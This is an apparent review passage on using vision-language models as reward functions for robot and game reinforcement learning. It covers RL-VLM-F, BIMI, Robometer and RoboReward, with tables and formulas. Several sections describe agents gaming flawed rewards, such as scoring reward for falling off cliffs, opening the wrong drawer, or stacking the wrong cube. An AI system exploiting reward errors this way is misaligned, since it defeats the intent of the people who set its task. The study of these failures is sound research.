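where P measures how closely the current image matches the last frame. If an agent matches the final image at 0.9 but has covered the earlier frames only to 0.2, it gets 0.18. ORCA averaged 0.57 on the ten tasks. When the researchers sped up most of each demonstration by five to ten times, it still averaged 0.50, while RoboCLIP failed every task.

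Some tasks do require the agent to follow the video's sequence. In Stick-Push, the robot has to pick up a stick and use it to push a bottle. An agent trained from scratch on ORCA's reward went straight for the bottle and ignored the stick, which fails the task. Huey and colleagues fixed this by first training the agent on a reward that makes it spend equal time on every part of the video. Using the stick is part of the task, but the twirl in the hinge video probably wasn't, and a rule that requires every frame would require the twirl too.

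Luo and colleagues use the video to guide the agent early on, then rely more on the task reward. Their method learns a score f for each state from the video comparisons, then adds a term that averages log σ(f(s) − f(s′)), where σ is the logistic function and s′ comes from the agent's own best-matching episodes. They say this term vanishes once the agent behaves like those episodes, but under the formula it only weakens. When the two scores are equal, the term is log ½, or about −0.69, and raising f(s) still increases it at half the rate it did when the agent was far behind. The video therefore keeps some influence over style. Their method outperformed RoboCLIP on a set of 19 tasks, but it needs a hand-written task reward.

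Alakuijala and colleagues tried to separate what the robot should accomplish from how it moves. Their model learns from captioned videos of many different robots, and training penalizes it whenever its score falls during a successful episode. Combined with a sparse success reward, it reached 72% on the six unseen tasks. When they trained it only on real-robot videos and tested it on 25 simulated tasks, its advantage over the sparse reward was smaller, at 63% against 58%.

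Most demonstrations show only success, so a model trained on them may never learn what failure looks like. Zhang and colleagues' ReWiND creates examples of failure by playing part of a video backwards. For instance, rewinding a video of a robot grasping a cup makes the robot seem to drop it. For a 20-frame video that stops at frame 12 and rewinds four frames, the target score rises to 0.6 and falls back to 0.4. Without rewinding, the model's rank correlation on failed, nearly successful and successful episodes dropped from 0.82 to 0.56. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training with ReWiND raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. But a person still had to signal each success, which earned the agent a large bonus. The experiments also include no hand-written dense reward.

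*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its own reward with RoboCLIP and with the benchmark's dense reward. Its method rewards the agent for getting closer to goals produced by a pretrained video generator. In a grasping example, this agent finished in fewer steps than agents trained on either of the other rewards. Finishing sooner is an advantage, but it is weak evidence that the generated goal matched what a person wanted.

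*From Demonstrations to Rewards* turns the demonstrations into a written instruction, which can state explicitly what doesn't matter. One instruction includes the phrase "Ignore slight rotation or minor misalignment". A designer could read it and add that the robot needn't twirl its wrist. The instructions aren't always accurate, however. One calls a blue stick red because that wording suited the model's perception better. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, agents trained with the optimised instruction succeeded about as often as agents trained with a hand-written success check. The designer had supplied 20 demonstrations with each moment labelled as success or not, so the model had received the check's definition of success through the labels.

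## RL-VLM-F, a reward learned from a model's preferences

Gemini, GPT-4V and similar models can describe how two images differ, which CLIP can't do. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues asked such a model which of two images came closer to a written goal, then trained a reward network on its answers. On one robot task, Sweep Into, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on preferences taken from the benchmark's hand-written reward. This is the most direct evidence that a foundation model's reward can capture a designer's intent better than a hand-written one. But the result has several other possible explanations, and later experiments mostly favour the hand-written rewards.

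### From choices to a reward

The policy and the reward network both start with random parameters. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The agent practises with the current reward and stores images of what happened.
2. The program draws random pairs of these images and asks the vision-language model which one better meets the goal.
3. The reward network learns from the answers.
4. The program recalculates the reward for all the agent's stored experience, and the agent goes back to practising.

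On the robot-arm tasks, the program asked for 40 comparisons every 4,000 steps, up to 20,000 in total. Each comparison takes two requests. The program first asks the model to describe both images and any difference in how well they achieve the goal. It then gives the model that description and asks for a label, which is 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better and −1 if the model can't tell. Training ignores the pairs labelled −1. When the researchers asked for the label in a single request, agents did worse on three of the four tasks they tried. The designer writes only the goal, such as "to open the drawer", and the rest of the prompt stays the same for every task.

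To turn choices into numbers, the method uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If the network gives images A and B the rewards r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that A is preferred is

P = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

With rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, this is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or about 0.73. The network then pays a penalty of −log P for the choice that the vision-language model actually made, which is 0.31 if it chose A and 1.31 if it chose B. Reducing these penalties widens the gap between the rewards in the first case and narrows it in the second. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would give the same probability. (The real network's outputs always lie between −1 and 1.)

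This formula works fairly well even when the model's answers are inconsistent. If the model picks images like A over images like B 70% of the time, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so A still gets the higher reward. But if the model usually prefers the wrong image, the network learns to give that image the higher reward.

The procedure builds on PEBBLE, an earlier method for learning from human preferences, but replaces the annotator with the vision-language model. Text-only models can also label preferences, as GPT-4 did for an agent in a maze.

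### Seven tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, three tasks from the Metaworld robot-arm benchmark (opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole) and three tasks with soft materials or liquid (folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it). Gemini-Pro labelled the images for every task except cloth folding, where it did poorly, so they used GPT-4V instead.

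On all seven tasks, RL-VLM-F did better than every other method based on a vision-language model. Similarity scores from CLIP and the related model BLIP-2 were good enough only for CartPole. Text-only RoboCLIP did poorly on all three Metaworld tasks, the only ones the researchers tried it on.

CLIP's failure may partly depend on how the agents learned. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a fixed set of recorded episodes for four Metaworld tasks. CLIP rewards gave an average success rate of 59.5%, close to RL-VLM-F's 61.7%. But about half of the recorded episodes were successful, so an agent could do fairly well whatever its reward. Agents that simply imitated the episodes, without any reward, averaged 51.9%.

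The original experiments' most useful comparison for judging intent replaced Gemini's preference labels with labels from each benchmark's hand-written reward. RL-VLM-F did as well as or better than this version on six of the seven tasks, all except cloth folding. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues also trained agents directly on the hand-written rewards, and report that RL-VLM-F's final performance could match theirs on most tasks. A one-sentence task description and a model can therefore often replace a hand-written reward with little loss in performance, but this doesn't show that the model captures the designer's intent better. The researchers cite the Sweep Into task as evidence that it does.

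### Comparing images or scoring them

Wang and colleagues chose preferences because they expected raw scores to be noisy and inconsistent. To check this, they had the same model score single images from 0 to 1, using the same number of queries, and trained a network to predict the scores. Preferences produced better agents than scores on all seven tasks. On the drawer-opening task, the reward learned from scores stayed at zero throughout, probably because the model gave most images a score of 0. Comparisons make this less likely, since one failed attempt can still be better than another.

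Better training can fix some of these problems with scores. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* introduces ERL-VLM, which has Gemini rate each attempt on a short scale such as bad, average and good. Nearly every attempt early in training is bad, so a network trained in the ordinary way tended to give everything the most common rating. To prevent this, ERL-VLM puts examples of every rating in each training batch and uses a penalty that is less sensitive to wrong labels. It outperformed RL-VLM-F on six of seven groups of tasks and did about as well on opening a drawer.

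A finer rating scale didn't always help. Two levels worked best for Sweep Into, where the cube is either in the hole or not, and three worked best for the drawer, which can be partly open. Performance on both tasks was worse with four. The original comparison thus shows that preferences beat a simple way of using scores, but not that they beat scores in general.

### How often the model chooses correctly

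Wang and colleagues sorted the image pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in progress, then compared the model's labels with the benchmark's. As the difference grew, the model made fewer mistakes and was less often uncertain. The trend was clearest for the CartPole, drawer and football tasks. On every task, the model gave more correct labels than incorrect ones.

This pattern suggests that the model can tell an open drawer from a closed one more reliably than it can tell a half-open drawer from one slightly more open. An agent also needs the finer distinctions to know which small movements help. When the researchers plotted the learned reward over an expert's successful episode, it followed progress better than the reward learned from raw scores, but it had many small peaks.

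In later work, Luu and colleagues showed Gemini three frames from each attempt, and its labels were right 69 to 81% of the time. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used much smaller models that run on a single graphics processor. For each task, they tested every pair from a set of 100 images in both orders and found accuracies between 48% and 75%.

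One of the small models also had a strong bias towards the second image, choosing it at least 80% of the time on all four Metaworld tasks and 94% of the time on the window-opening task. Because the program draws the pairs in random order, similar pairs often get opposite labels, which pushes the rewards for the two images closer together. A bias like this mostly makes the reward less informative, rather than wrong as it would be if the model consistently misunderstood the goal.

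A single image also doesn't show how the robot reached that state. In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) drew the arm's path on the final image and report that this improved label accuracy by about 15 to 20%. Their agents succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for standard approaches. But their method also adds a term to the reward network's training that is meant to stop the network overvaluing failed attempts. As written, the term raises the reward for whatever the agent currently does, so it could reinforce bad habits.

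### Sweep Into

In Sweep Into, the arm only has to push a green cube into a hole in the table, but the benchmark's hand-written reward also includes a term for grasping the cube. Agents trained on Gemini's preferences succeeded more often than agents trained on preferences derived from the hand-written reward. Wang and colleagues suspect the grasping term is the reason. If they are right, Gemini's preferences were closer to what people want than the hand-written reward was.

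Wang and colleagues counted successes with Metaworld's own check, so Gemini didn't grade the agents trained on its preferences. This makes the result better evidence than many comparisons of rewards.

The explanation is only a suspicion, because Wang and colleagues don't report a test without the grasping term. They could have deleted it from the formula, relabelled the pairs and trained new agents. If those agents had caught up, the term would have been the likely cause of the gap.

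Another difficulty is that the researchers made the robot arm transparent in the Metaworld images so that the model would focus on the objects. Gemini therefore couldn't have rewarded grasping even if it had misread the task. The researchers had already decided that the arm's position didn't matter, and they built that decision into the images.

Hiding the arm may also have put the hand-written reward at a disadvantage. The paper's description suggests that the reward network in this comparison learned from the same armless images, although its labels came from a formula that accounts for the gripper. If the cube is in the same place in two states but the gripper has a better hold on it in one, the formula scores that state higher. The two images are identical without the arm, so the network can't learn to tell them apart, and the label acts as noise. An agent trained directly on the formula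 would not have this problem.

Labels also don't record how much better one outcome is than another. If a formula gives 10 for a cube in the hole, 2 for a near miss and 1 for a poor attempt, the labels record only the order. An agent trained on the formula would learn that success is worth far more than a near miss, but one trained on the labels might not.

Wang and colleagues also started each Metaworld episode with the gripper close to the object, while the benchmark's hand-written rewards were written for a harder starting position. The closer start makes it less important for a reward to guide the arm towards the object, which is one of the main purposes of a shaped reward.

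The goal sentence may be the biggest problem for the claim about intent. A person wrote it, and it already stated an objective, "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". In a simulator, a programmer could turn that into a reward with one line of code, the negative of the distance. Wang and colleagues used this quantity as the true measure of progress when they examined the learned reward. In effect, they compared one person's formula, which had an unnecessary term, with another person's simpler objective, which a model applied to images. The model made the second objective usable without access to the cube's position, which would be valuable on a physical robot, but it didn't have to work out for itself that distance mattered.

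The learned reward didn't track that objective especially closely either. In the expert's successful episode, it peaked at the point of greatest progress on the drawer and football tasks, but not on Sweep Into. This is consistent with the reward being easier for an agent to learn from despite measuring success less accurately.

### Later comparisons with hand-written rewards

If the grasping term is a serious fault, agents trained directly on the hand-written reward should struggle too. In *GoalLadder*, Zakharov and Whiteson (2025) trained such agents on seven tasks, including Sweep Into. Their own method, which also uses a model's preferences, nearly matched these agents overall and clearly beat them on only one task, opening a drawer, where the agents sometimes reached the drawer without learning to pull it. They see this as another sign that good rewards are hard to write, but the faulty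 reward in their results was for a different task from the one in the original experiments.

Luu and colleagues used the same goal sentence for Sweep Into as Wang and colleagues. They trained some agents on Gemini's preferences and others on ground-truth preferences, with the same learning algorithm and recorded episodes. The agents trained on ground-truth preferences succeeded 84.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for those trained on Gemini's. Gemini labeled about 31% of pairs incorrectly. The ground-truth labels may not come from the formula with the grasping term, so this is not an exact repeat of the original comparison. Even so, the result suggests that label errors can reduce success much more than the model's understanding of the task improves it.

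Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, reran RL-VLM-F with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and compared it with an "oracle", presumably an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward. The table gives success rates in per cent. The results for agents that learned from recorded episodes come from Luu and colleagues, and the rest come from Katkuri and colleagues.

| Task | How agents learned | Model's preferences | Ground-truth labels or oracle |
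|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | Recorded episodes | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Sweep Into | Recorded episodes | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Slide plate | Recorded episodes | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| Open door | Recorded episodes | 70.9 | 85.0 |
| Open drawer | Practice | 92 | 86 |
| Close door | Practice | 39 | 100 |
| Press button | Practice | 28 | 88 |

The model's preferences beat the oracle only in sliding the plate and in the second drawer experiment, and both leads are small compared with the variation between training runs. In that drawer experiment, four of the five oracle runs succeeded at least 90% of the time, and a single run at 45% lowered the average. The oracle's leads in the other experiments are mostly much larger.

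Katkuri and colleagues used only 728 comparisons per run, though, while the original experiments used up to 20,000, so their results don't show how well the newer model would do with more. They also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning.

Katkuri and colleagues' prompts show how much of the objective a person may still have to write. For the door, they told the model to judge the door's angle and not the gripper's position. For the button, they told it to rank images by how much of the shaft is visible between the button's cap and its box, and to break ties by preferring the image with the gripper nearer the button and better aligned with it. The button prompt is close to a hand-written shaped reward, with one term for the object and another for the gripper, except that it is in English and the model estimates the quantities from a picture. They also made the robot transparent and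 tried several camera positions to find tasks that worked. The models they tested had particular trouble with grasping.

### Making better use of unreliable choices

Several newer methods try to learn more from each comparison. Katkuri and colleagues had the model rank three to five images at a time, but after correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no statistically significant advantage to training on whole rankings rather than splitting them into pairs. Choosing more varied images seemed to help much more. With one ranking of three images per round, agents opened the drawer 27% of the time when the images were random and 93% when they came from different stages of the task. This result comes from only three training runs, but it agrees with the finding that models choose more accurately between images that differ a lot.

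GoalLadder uses comparisons to find an image of the goal. It keeps up to ten candidate images and rates them the way chess players are rated, so a candidate's rating rises when the model prefers it to another. The expected result of a comparison follows the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where a lead of 174 points gives the same expected result, 0.73, as a reward gap of 1. The agent's reward increases as its current image gets closer to the top-rated candidate, as measured by a separate network that has learned to compress images from the task.

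One wrong answer therefore changes a rating only slightly and may not affect the target. Zakharov and Whiteson report an average success rate of about 95% for GoalLadder, against about 45% for RL-VLM-F. They left the robot visible and gave RL-VLM-F the same small number of queries as GoalLadder, and both choices probably lowered RL-VLM-F's success rate. GoalLadder's specification is also easier to check, because a designer can see whether the target image shows the intended result. But the image contains irrelevant details, such as the arm's exact posture, and the reward may favour those too.

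Another approach is to ask people about the doubtful cases. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) started with labels from LIV, a model similar to CLIP. Their method keeps a label if the reward network broadly agrees with it, and reverses it if the network gives it less than one chance in 1,000. People then label a sample of the pairs in between. With 1,000 human labels, agents did about as well as PEBBLE agents with 2,000. After the model had adapted to a related task, 500 were enough. LIV's labels alone didn't produce useful agents, even with the filtering. Ghosh and colleagues don't describe their annotators, and experiments of this kind often replace people with a script based on the benchmark's reward. If they did so here, the labels reflect that reward rather than anyone's judgement.

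Luu and colleagues' method, PLARE, trains the policy without a reward network, by making the actions in preferred episodes more likely than those in rejected ones. This avoids errors in a learned reward, and it raised average success on the four Metaworld tasks from RL-VLM-F's 61.7% to 70.0%. But if the agent behaves badly in a new situation, researchers have no reward function to examine, so they can't tell whether the cause is a wrong reward or a wrong goal.

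Müller and Kudenko instead keep the hand-written success check and use the model's preferences only for potential-based shaping. They pass the learned reward r through the logistic function σ and set the potential to Φ = 0.9 × σ(r). A state with r = 0.2 has a potential of 0.49, and one with r = 1.2 has 0.69. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving from the lower-potential state to the higher one adds 0.19 to the reward, and moving back subtracts 0.20. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, however poor the labels are.

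Agents did badly on three of the five tasks in the main comparison when RL-VLM-F's reward was added directly to the success check, because labelling errors rewarded the wrong behaviour. With potential-based shaping instead, agents learned faster on all five tasks than with the success check alone. On the button task, they also learned faster than agents trained on the benchmark's hand-written dense reward, although only 59% of the model's labels were correct.

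Faster learning is weak evidence that a model has understood the goal. In a further test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and trained agents to open a door. More accurate labels generally led to faster learning. But after a slow start, even agents trained with entirely wrong labels overtook those that had only the success check. The researchers suggest that the shaping made the agents explore more, even though it pointed them away from the goal.

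## False positives, when the model rewards the wrong behaviour

Potential-based shaping protected Müller and Kudenko's agents from their model's mistakes. Most systems lack this protection because they use the model's score directly as the reward, so an agent can increase its reward by repeating behaviour that the model scores wrongly. A *false positive* is a reward for behaviour that doesn't meet the instruction, and a *false negative* is a missing reward for behaviour that does. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the two and concluded that false positives do more harm.

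### Worse than a reward for novelty

Huang and colleagues trained agents in three games that rarely give rewards of their own. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player avoids enemies and collects keys to get from room to room. In a Minigrid task, the agent moves through a grid of rooms and must touch at least three objects in the right order. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft.

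For each game, the agent had a written walkthrough with instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder", and a vision-language model rewarded it for matching the current one. The researchers tested two such rewards, Pixl2R, which compares the instruction with the latest frame, and ELLM-, which compares it with a stretch of recent play. Both used CLIP, fine-tuned on expert play, and gave the cosine similarity as the reward until the total for one instruction reached 2.0, when the walkthrough moved on to the next. An agent that scored 0.5 for four steps would therefore get the next instruction whether or not it had climbed down the ladder.

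The main comparison was with DEIR, a method that rewards the agent for novel observations and ignores the instructions. The table's scores combine the success rates on all the subtasks in a way that favours consistency. With two subtasks, an agent that succeeded half the time at each would score 50, but one that always succeeded at the first and never at the second would score only about 9.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
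|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

On average, Pixl2R scored 49% below the novelty reward, and ELLM- scored 41% below it. Both scored below agents with no added reward in every game, though the gap was negligible for ELLM- in Montezuma. Those agents learned only from the game's own reward, which is sparse and hand-written, so here foundation-model rewards did worse than a weak baseline they usually beat.

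False positives explain only part of this. The Crafter walkthrough was a fixed list that didn't cover how to respond to zombie attacks, and Huang and colleagues found that none of the agents following it outperformed those without it. In Minigrid, whose graphics are abstract shapes, the models also missed many real successes.

### Similar words and missing steps

Huang and colleagues describe two ways cosine similarity produces false positives. One is that similar wording can describe very different outcomes. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their vectors may be close, and an agent that takes the wrong pill may get nearly the full reward.

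The score is also insensitive to whether the agent completes every step of a task in the right order. An agent told to "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" may get a high score just for picking up the tool. An agent told to "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance" may get one for doing both in the wrong order, which could be dangerous.

To test for these faults, the researchers spoiled correctly matched pairs of clips and instructions. They played clips backwards, added "do not" to instructions, joined two pairs and swapped the order of the clips or the sentences, or cut half of a joined pair. The models still gave the spoiled pairs high scores in all three games, even though their fine-tuning had included similar pairs as examples not to reward. One of the tests is debatable, because an agent that performs two actions when the instruction names only the first has arguably done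 what it was told.

These errors affected training too. In Montezuma, agents collected rewards across large areas of the map, including for falling off cliffs.

An ordinary accuracy test might not have revealed much of the problem. On held-out examples from Crafter, ELLM- had a reported precision of 0.98, meaning that only 2% of its rewards were false, yet its agents did badly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to agents encountering situations unlike the test examples. That is plausible, but the poor walkthrough could also explain the result. The precision figure is also doubtful, because with the reported recall of 0.97 it would give an F1 score of about 0.98, whereas the paper reports 0.85.

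### False rewards and missed rewards

Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly by replacing the model with a program that had access to the true subgoals. One version left out the reward for some percentage of the subgoals. Another rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The false rewards lowered the agents' scores more than the missing rewards did.

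The same error rate can change the total reward by different amounts, though. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and ten subgoals worth 1 point each. An error rate of 30% would either remove 3 points of real reward or add 30 points of false reward.

A second experiment used simulated rewards in three rooms of Montezuma, where the agent had to leave through a particular door. Some agents also received a novelty reward, this time from a method called RND.

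| Reward for following instructions | Novelty reward | Agents reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% |
| Perfect | No | 100% |
| None | Yes | 100% |
| Perfect | Yes | 100% |
| Also pays a little near each target | Yes | 73.3% |
| Ignores the order of instructions | Yes | 16.7% |

When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, agents kept trying to carry out the last one, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key. The novelty reward was not enough to stop this.

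Huang and colleagues treat agents with only a novelty reward as a case where every instruction reward is missing. Because those agents always reached the exit, the researchers conclude that missed rewards do less harm than false ones. But without the novelty reward, agents with no instruction reward never reached the exit, while those with a perfect one always did. Missed rewards did little harm here only because the novelty reward also led agents to the exit.

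The paper also gives a theoretical argument, which treats the model's score as a forecast of the reward an agent can still expect from its current state. If the forecast is too low, a good state looks ordinary, but the agent may still find it by exploring. If the forecast is too high, the agent is drawn to a bad state, spends more time there and may encounter more false rewards nearby, so the error can grow. Huang and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem that puts an upper limit on the harm from forecasts that are pessimistic in a particular sense. They found no such simple limit for overestimates, because the harm depends on where the misled agent goes.

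The argument assumes that recognisable states mark the completion of each instruction, and that the forecast depends only on the current state. ELLM- instead uses a stretch of play, and the researchers acknowledge they have no rigorous justification for extending the theory to it. The theory also compares upper limits on the harm, and these limits may not reflect how fast agents actually learn.

Missed rewards can also break the theory's requirement that forecasts be pessimistic. A forecast counts as pessimistic only if it is no higher than what the best next step appears to offer, based on the forecasts for the states that follow. Suppose the model correctly forecasts 0.9 for one state but misses the value of every state after it and forecasts 0 for them. None of these forecasts is higher than the true value, but the first is no longer pessimistic because it is higher than the later forecasts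 justify. The theory therefore gives a good reason to worry about false positives, but it doesn't prove that false negatives are safer.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) also found that false positives do more harm than false negatives, in robots that move on to a new command when a detector reports that the previous one is complete. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false positives hurt performance drastically and false negatives only moderately. But the simulated errors were independent of one another, so a detector that missed a success would probably catch it moments later, whereas a real detector might keep missing it.

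### BIMI, a more cautious reward

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BIMI, pays at most once per instruction and pays less for instructions that the model thinks the agent is fulfilling all the time:

r = max(B − p, 0)

B is 1 if the similarity reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the threshold so that about 90% of correctly matched examples would pass. The value p is the fraction of steps in the previous training round on which the agent passed the threshold for that instruction. If the model detected ladder-climbing on 30% of steps, the reward for climbing the ladder would be 0.7.

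The researchers chose the threshold using only correct examples, so it limits how many real successes the model misses but doesn't directly limit false positives. A wrong clip that scores as highly as a right one still passes. Giving the reward only once limits how much the agent can gain from the error.

| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R with BIMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
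| ELLM- with BIMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BIMI, and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BIMI, and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BIMI improved the average score by 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-, mostly because of gains in Minigrid. It lowered scores in Crafter, where the agent has to repeat actions such as drinking water to survive, because BIMI gives less reward for frequent actions. In Montezuma, combining BIMI with a novelty reward raised scores by at least 53% over novelty alone. The same combination made little difference over novelty alone in Minigrid, and in Crafter it did worse than no added reward.

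Later systems also require more confidence before giving a reward. In *VLAW* (2026), a model that judged robot videos with a yes or no too often labelled failures as successes. *VLAW* instead counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced the false positives.

### Robots that earned reward while failing

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* provides the clearest case of reward rising without success. A simulated robot arm had to place a nut on a peg, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model judged at every step whether the task was finished. Over five training runs, the reward from the model rose, but the robot never completed the task. On clips from three expert demonstrations, the same model had reported success in 5.3% of unfinished attempts and only 0.6% of finished ones, so it was more likely to give a reward before the nut was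 on the peg than after.

The paper's remedy is to rewrite the instruction, giving 100 times as much weight to avoiding false positives as to recognising successes. When the robot had to put a can in a container, the new wording cut the false positive rate from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of successes it recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. For fitting a square nut on a peg, false positives fell from 1.4% to 0% and recognised successes from 33.3% to 6.7%. Policies trained with the new wording did better on both tasks, which supports Huang and colleagues' view. However, the percentages come from successful demonstrations, so they don't show how often the model would reward a learning robot's failures.

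In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested two reward models, RoboReward and their own Robometer, on a physical robot arm. Each model supplied the reward and determined when the robot had succeeded. The policy started with a 20% success rate on a single-stage task. During training, 45 of the 51 successes RoboReward detected were false, often because the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer detected 18 successes, all of them real. After about 40 minutes of practice, the success rate reached 55% with RoboReward and 85% with Robometer.

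The robot still improved with RoboReward even though 88% of the reported successes were false, so false positives don't always prevent learning. They did more harm in a two-stage task. The robot first had to put corn in a pot, but RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the corn landed nearby, which moved the robot on to the second stage. After training, the robot often dropped the corn in the dish rack. Its success rate stayed at 20%, compared with 70% when trained with Robometer.

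### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer avoided false positives on that robot, but not on every task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several. The success rate rose from 17.2% to 27.4%, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0%. When the reward was the simulator's exact check for task completion, the success rate rose to 31.1% and upper-drawer failures barely changed, at 15.7%. RoboReward had the same problem as Robometer.

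The usual tests would not reveal how poorly Robometer distinguishes successes from wrong-drawer failures. Success was rising, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But when the failure was a wrong drawer, that figure fell to 54%, close to chance. Wrong drawers made up only about 17% of failures, and the figure for the rest was 91%, so the overall figure stayed high (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85).

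Training with Robometer's rewards encouraged the robot to open the wrong drawer, even though successes scored slightly higher. To a first approximation, an outcome becomes more common if it earns a higher average reward than the outcomes it can replace. Before training, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while all attempts together averaged 0.32. Most failures made little progress and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

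In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so correct stacks competed directly with stacks of the wrong cube. For one arrangement of the cubes, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average reward of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in this arrangement but not in two others. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

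The drawer problem also appeared on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training in simulation with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the exact check.

To correct these false positives, Luo and colleagues take the final state of the simulation, move every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, and have Robometer score the new images. With this change, wrong-drawer failures stayed near their starting rate, and success at stacking in the troublesome arrangement rose from 19% to 82%. The correction works by adding a hand-written rule that moving other objects doesn't count as progress. It also needs a simulator for training, although the resulting policies worked on the physical robot.

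### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Better reward models make false positives rarer, as the comparison between Robometer and RoboReward shows, but a larger model isn't necessarily better. In two tests in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, replacing the 8-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one did not substantially improve the trained policies and sometimes made them worse. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) gives an example in which a robot had to put an onion in a pot but moved an egg instead. The smaller version of RoboReward scored this 4 out of 5, and the larger version scored it 5. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that even Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained on robotics data, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel.

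The remaining errors are also harder to notice. An agent that collects reward for falling off a cliff is obviously failing its task, but one that opens the right drawer more often than before looks like a success unless someone also counts how often it opens the wrong ones. Baumli and colleagues found no reward hacking within their training budget, but they based this on rising true reward, which would not rule out this kind of failure.

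None of these robot experiments trained a policy on rewards from the most capable general models of late 2026, so they can't show how many such errors those models still make. In tests where models answered questions about images, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

Luo and colleagues propose a check that would work with any reward model. Before training, researchers run the starting policy, label each failure by type and see whether any type scores higher than the outcomes it could replace. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and it was right in all nine of their studies, including seven where they made the prediction in advance. But someone has to decide which failures to label, and the starting policy has to produce them, so a mistake that appears only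 after the agent becomes more skilled would not be in the sample.

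## RoboReward, models trained to score robot videos

Robometer and RoboReward, the reward models in those robot experiments, are general-purpose vision-language models that their developers trained further on videos of robots. *RoboReward*, from January 2026, describes the model and a test set for comparing it with others. On a physical robot, policies trained on RoboReward's scores did nearly as well as policies trained on a person's judgements in one task and noticeably worse in another. The researchers did not test a hand-written reward on that robot.

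### Making failures out of successes

Most collections of robot recordings contain hardly any failures for a reward model to learn from. The RoboReward researchers took most of their videos from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot. They treated all of these as successes and gave them the top score on a five-point scale:

- 1: nothing relevant to the instruction has changed.
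- 2: there is a small but insufficient change.
- 3: there is good progress, but the result misses a major requirement or several requirements.
- 4: the result misses one minor requirement.
- 5: the result meets every requirement.

They then made failures from the same videos in two ways. First, they kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, counts as a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini described each video and planned an instruction for each score from 1 to 4, a small language model wrote the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checked them. Second, they kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that it might end with a drawer still half closed.

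These invented failures show a robot either competently doing something else or stopping early. A robot that is still learning also drops things and misses handles. The researchers took examples of those failures from RoboArena, where people test robot policies on tasks they choose and score each attempt, and converted the scores to the same five levels.

The full dataset has 54,135 examples, of which 45,072 are for training, and no task description appears in both the training and test sets. The researchers used the training examples to fine-tune the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL to predict the score from the instruction and the video.

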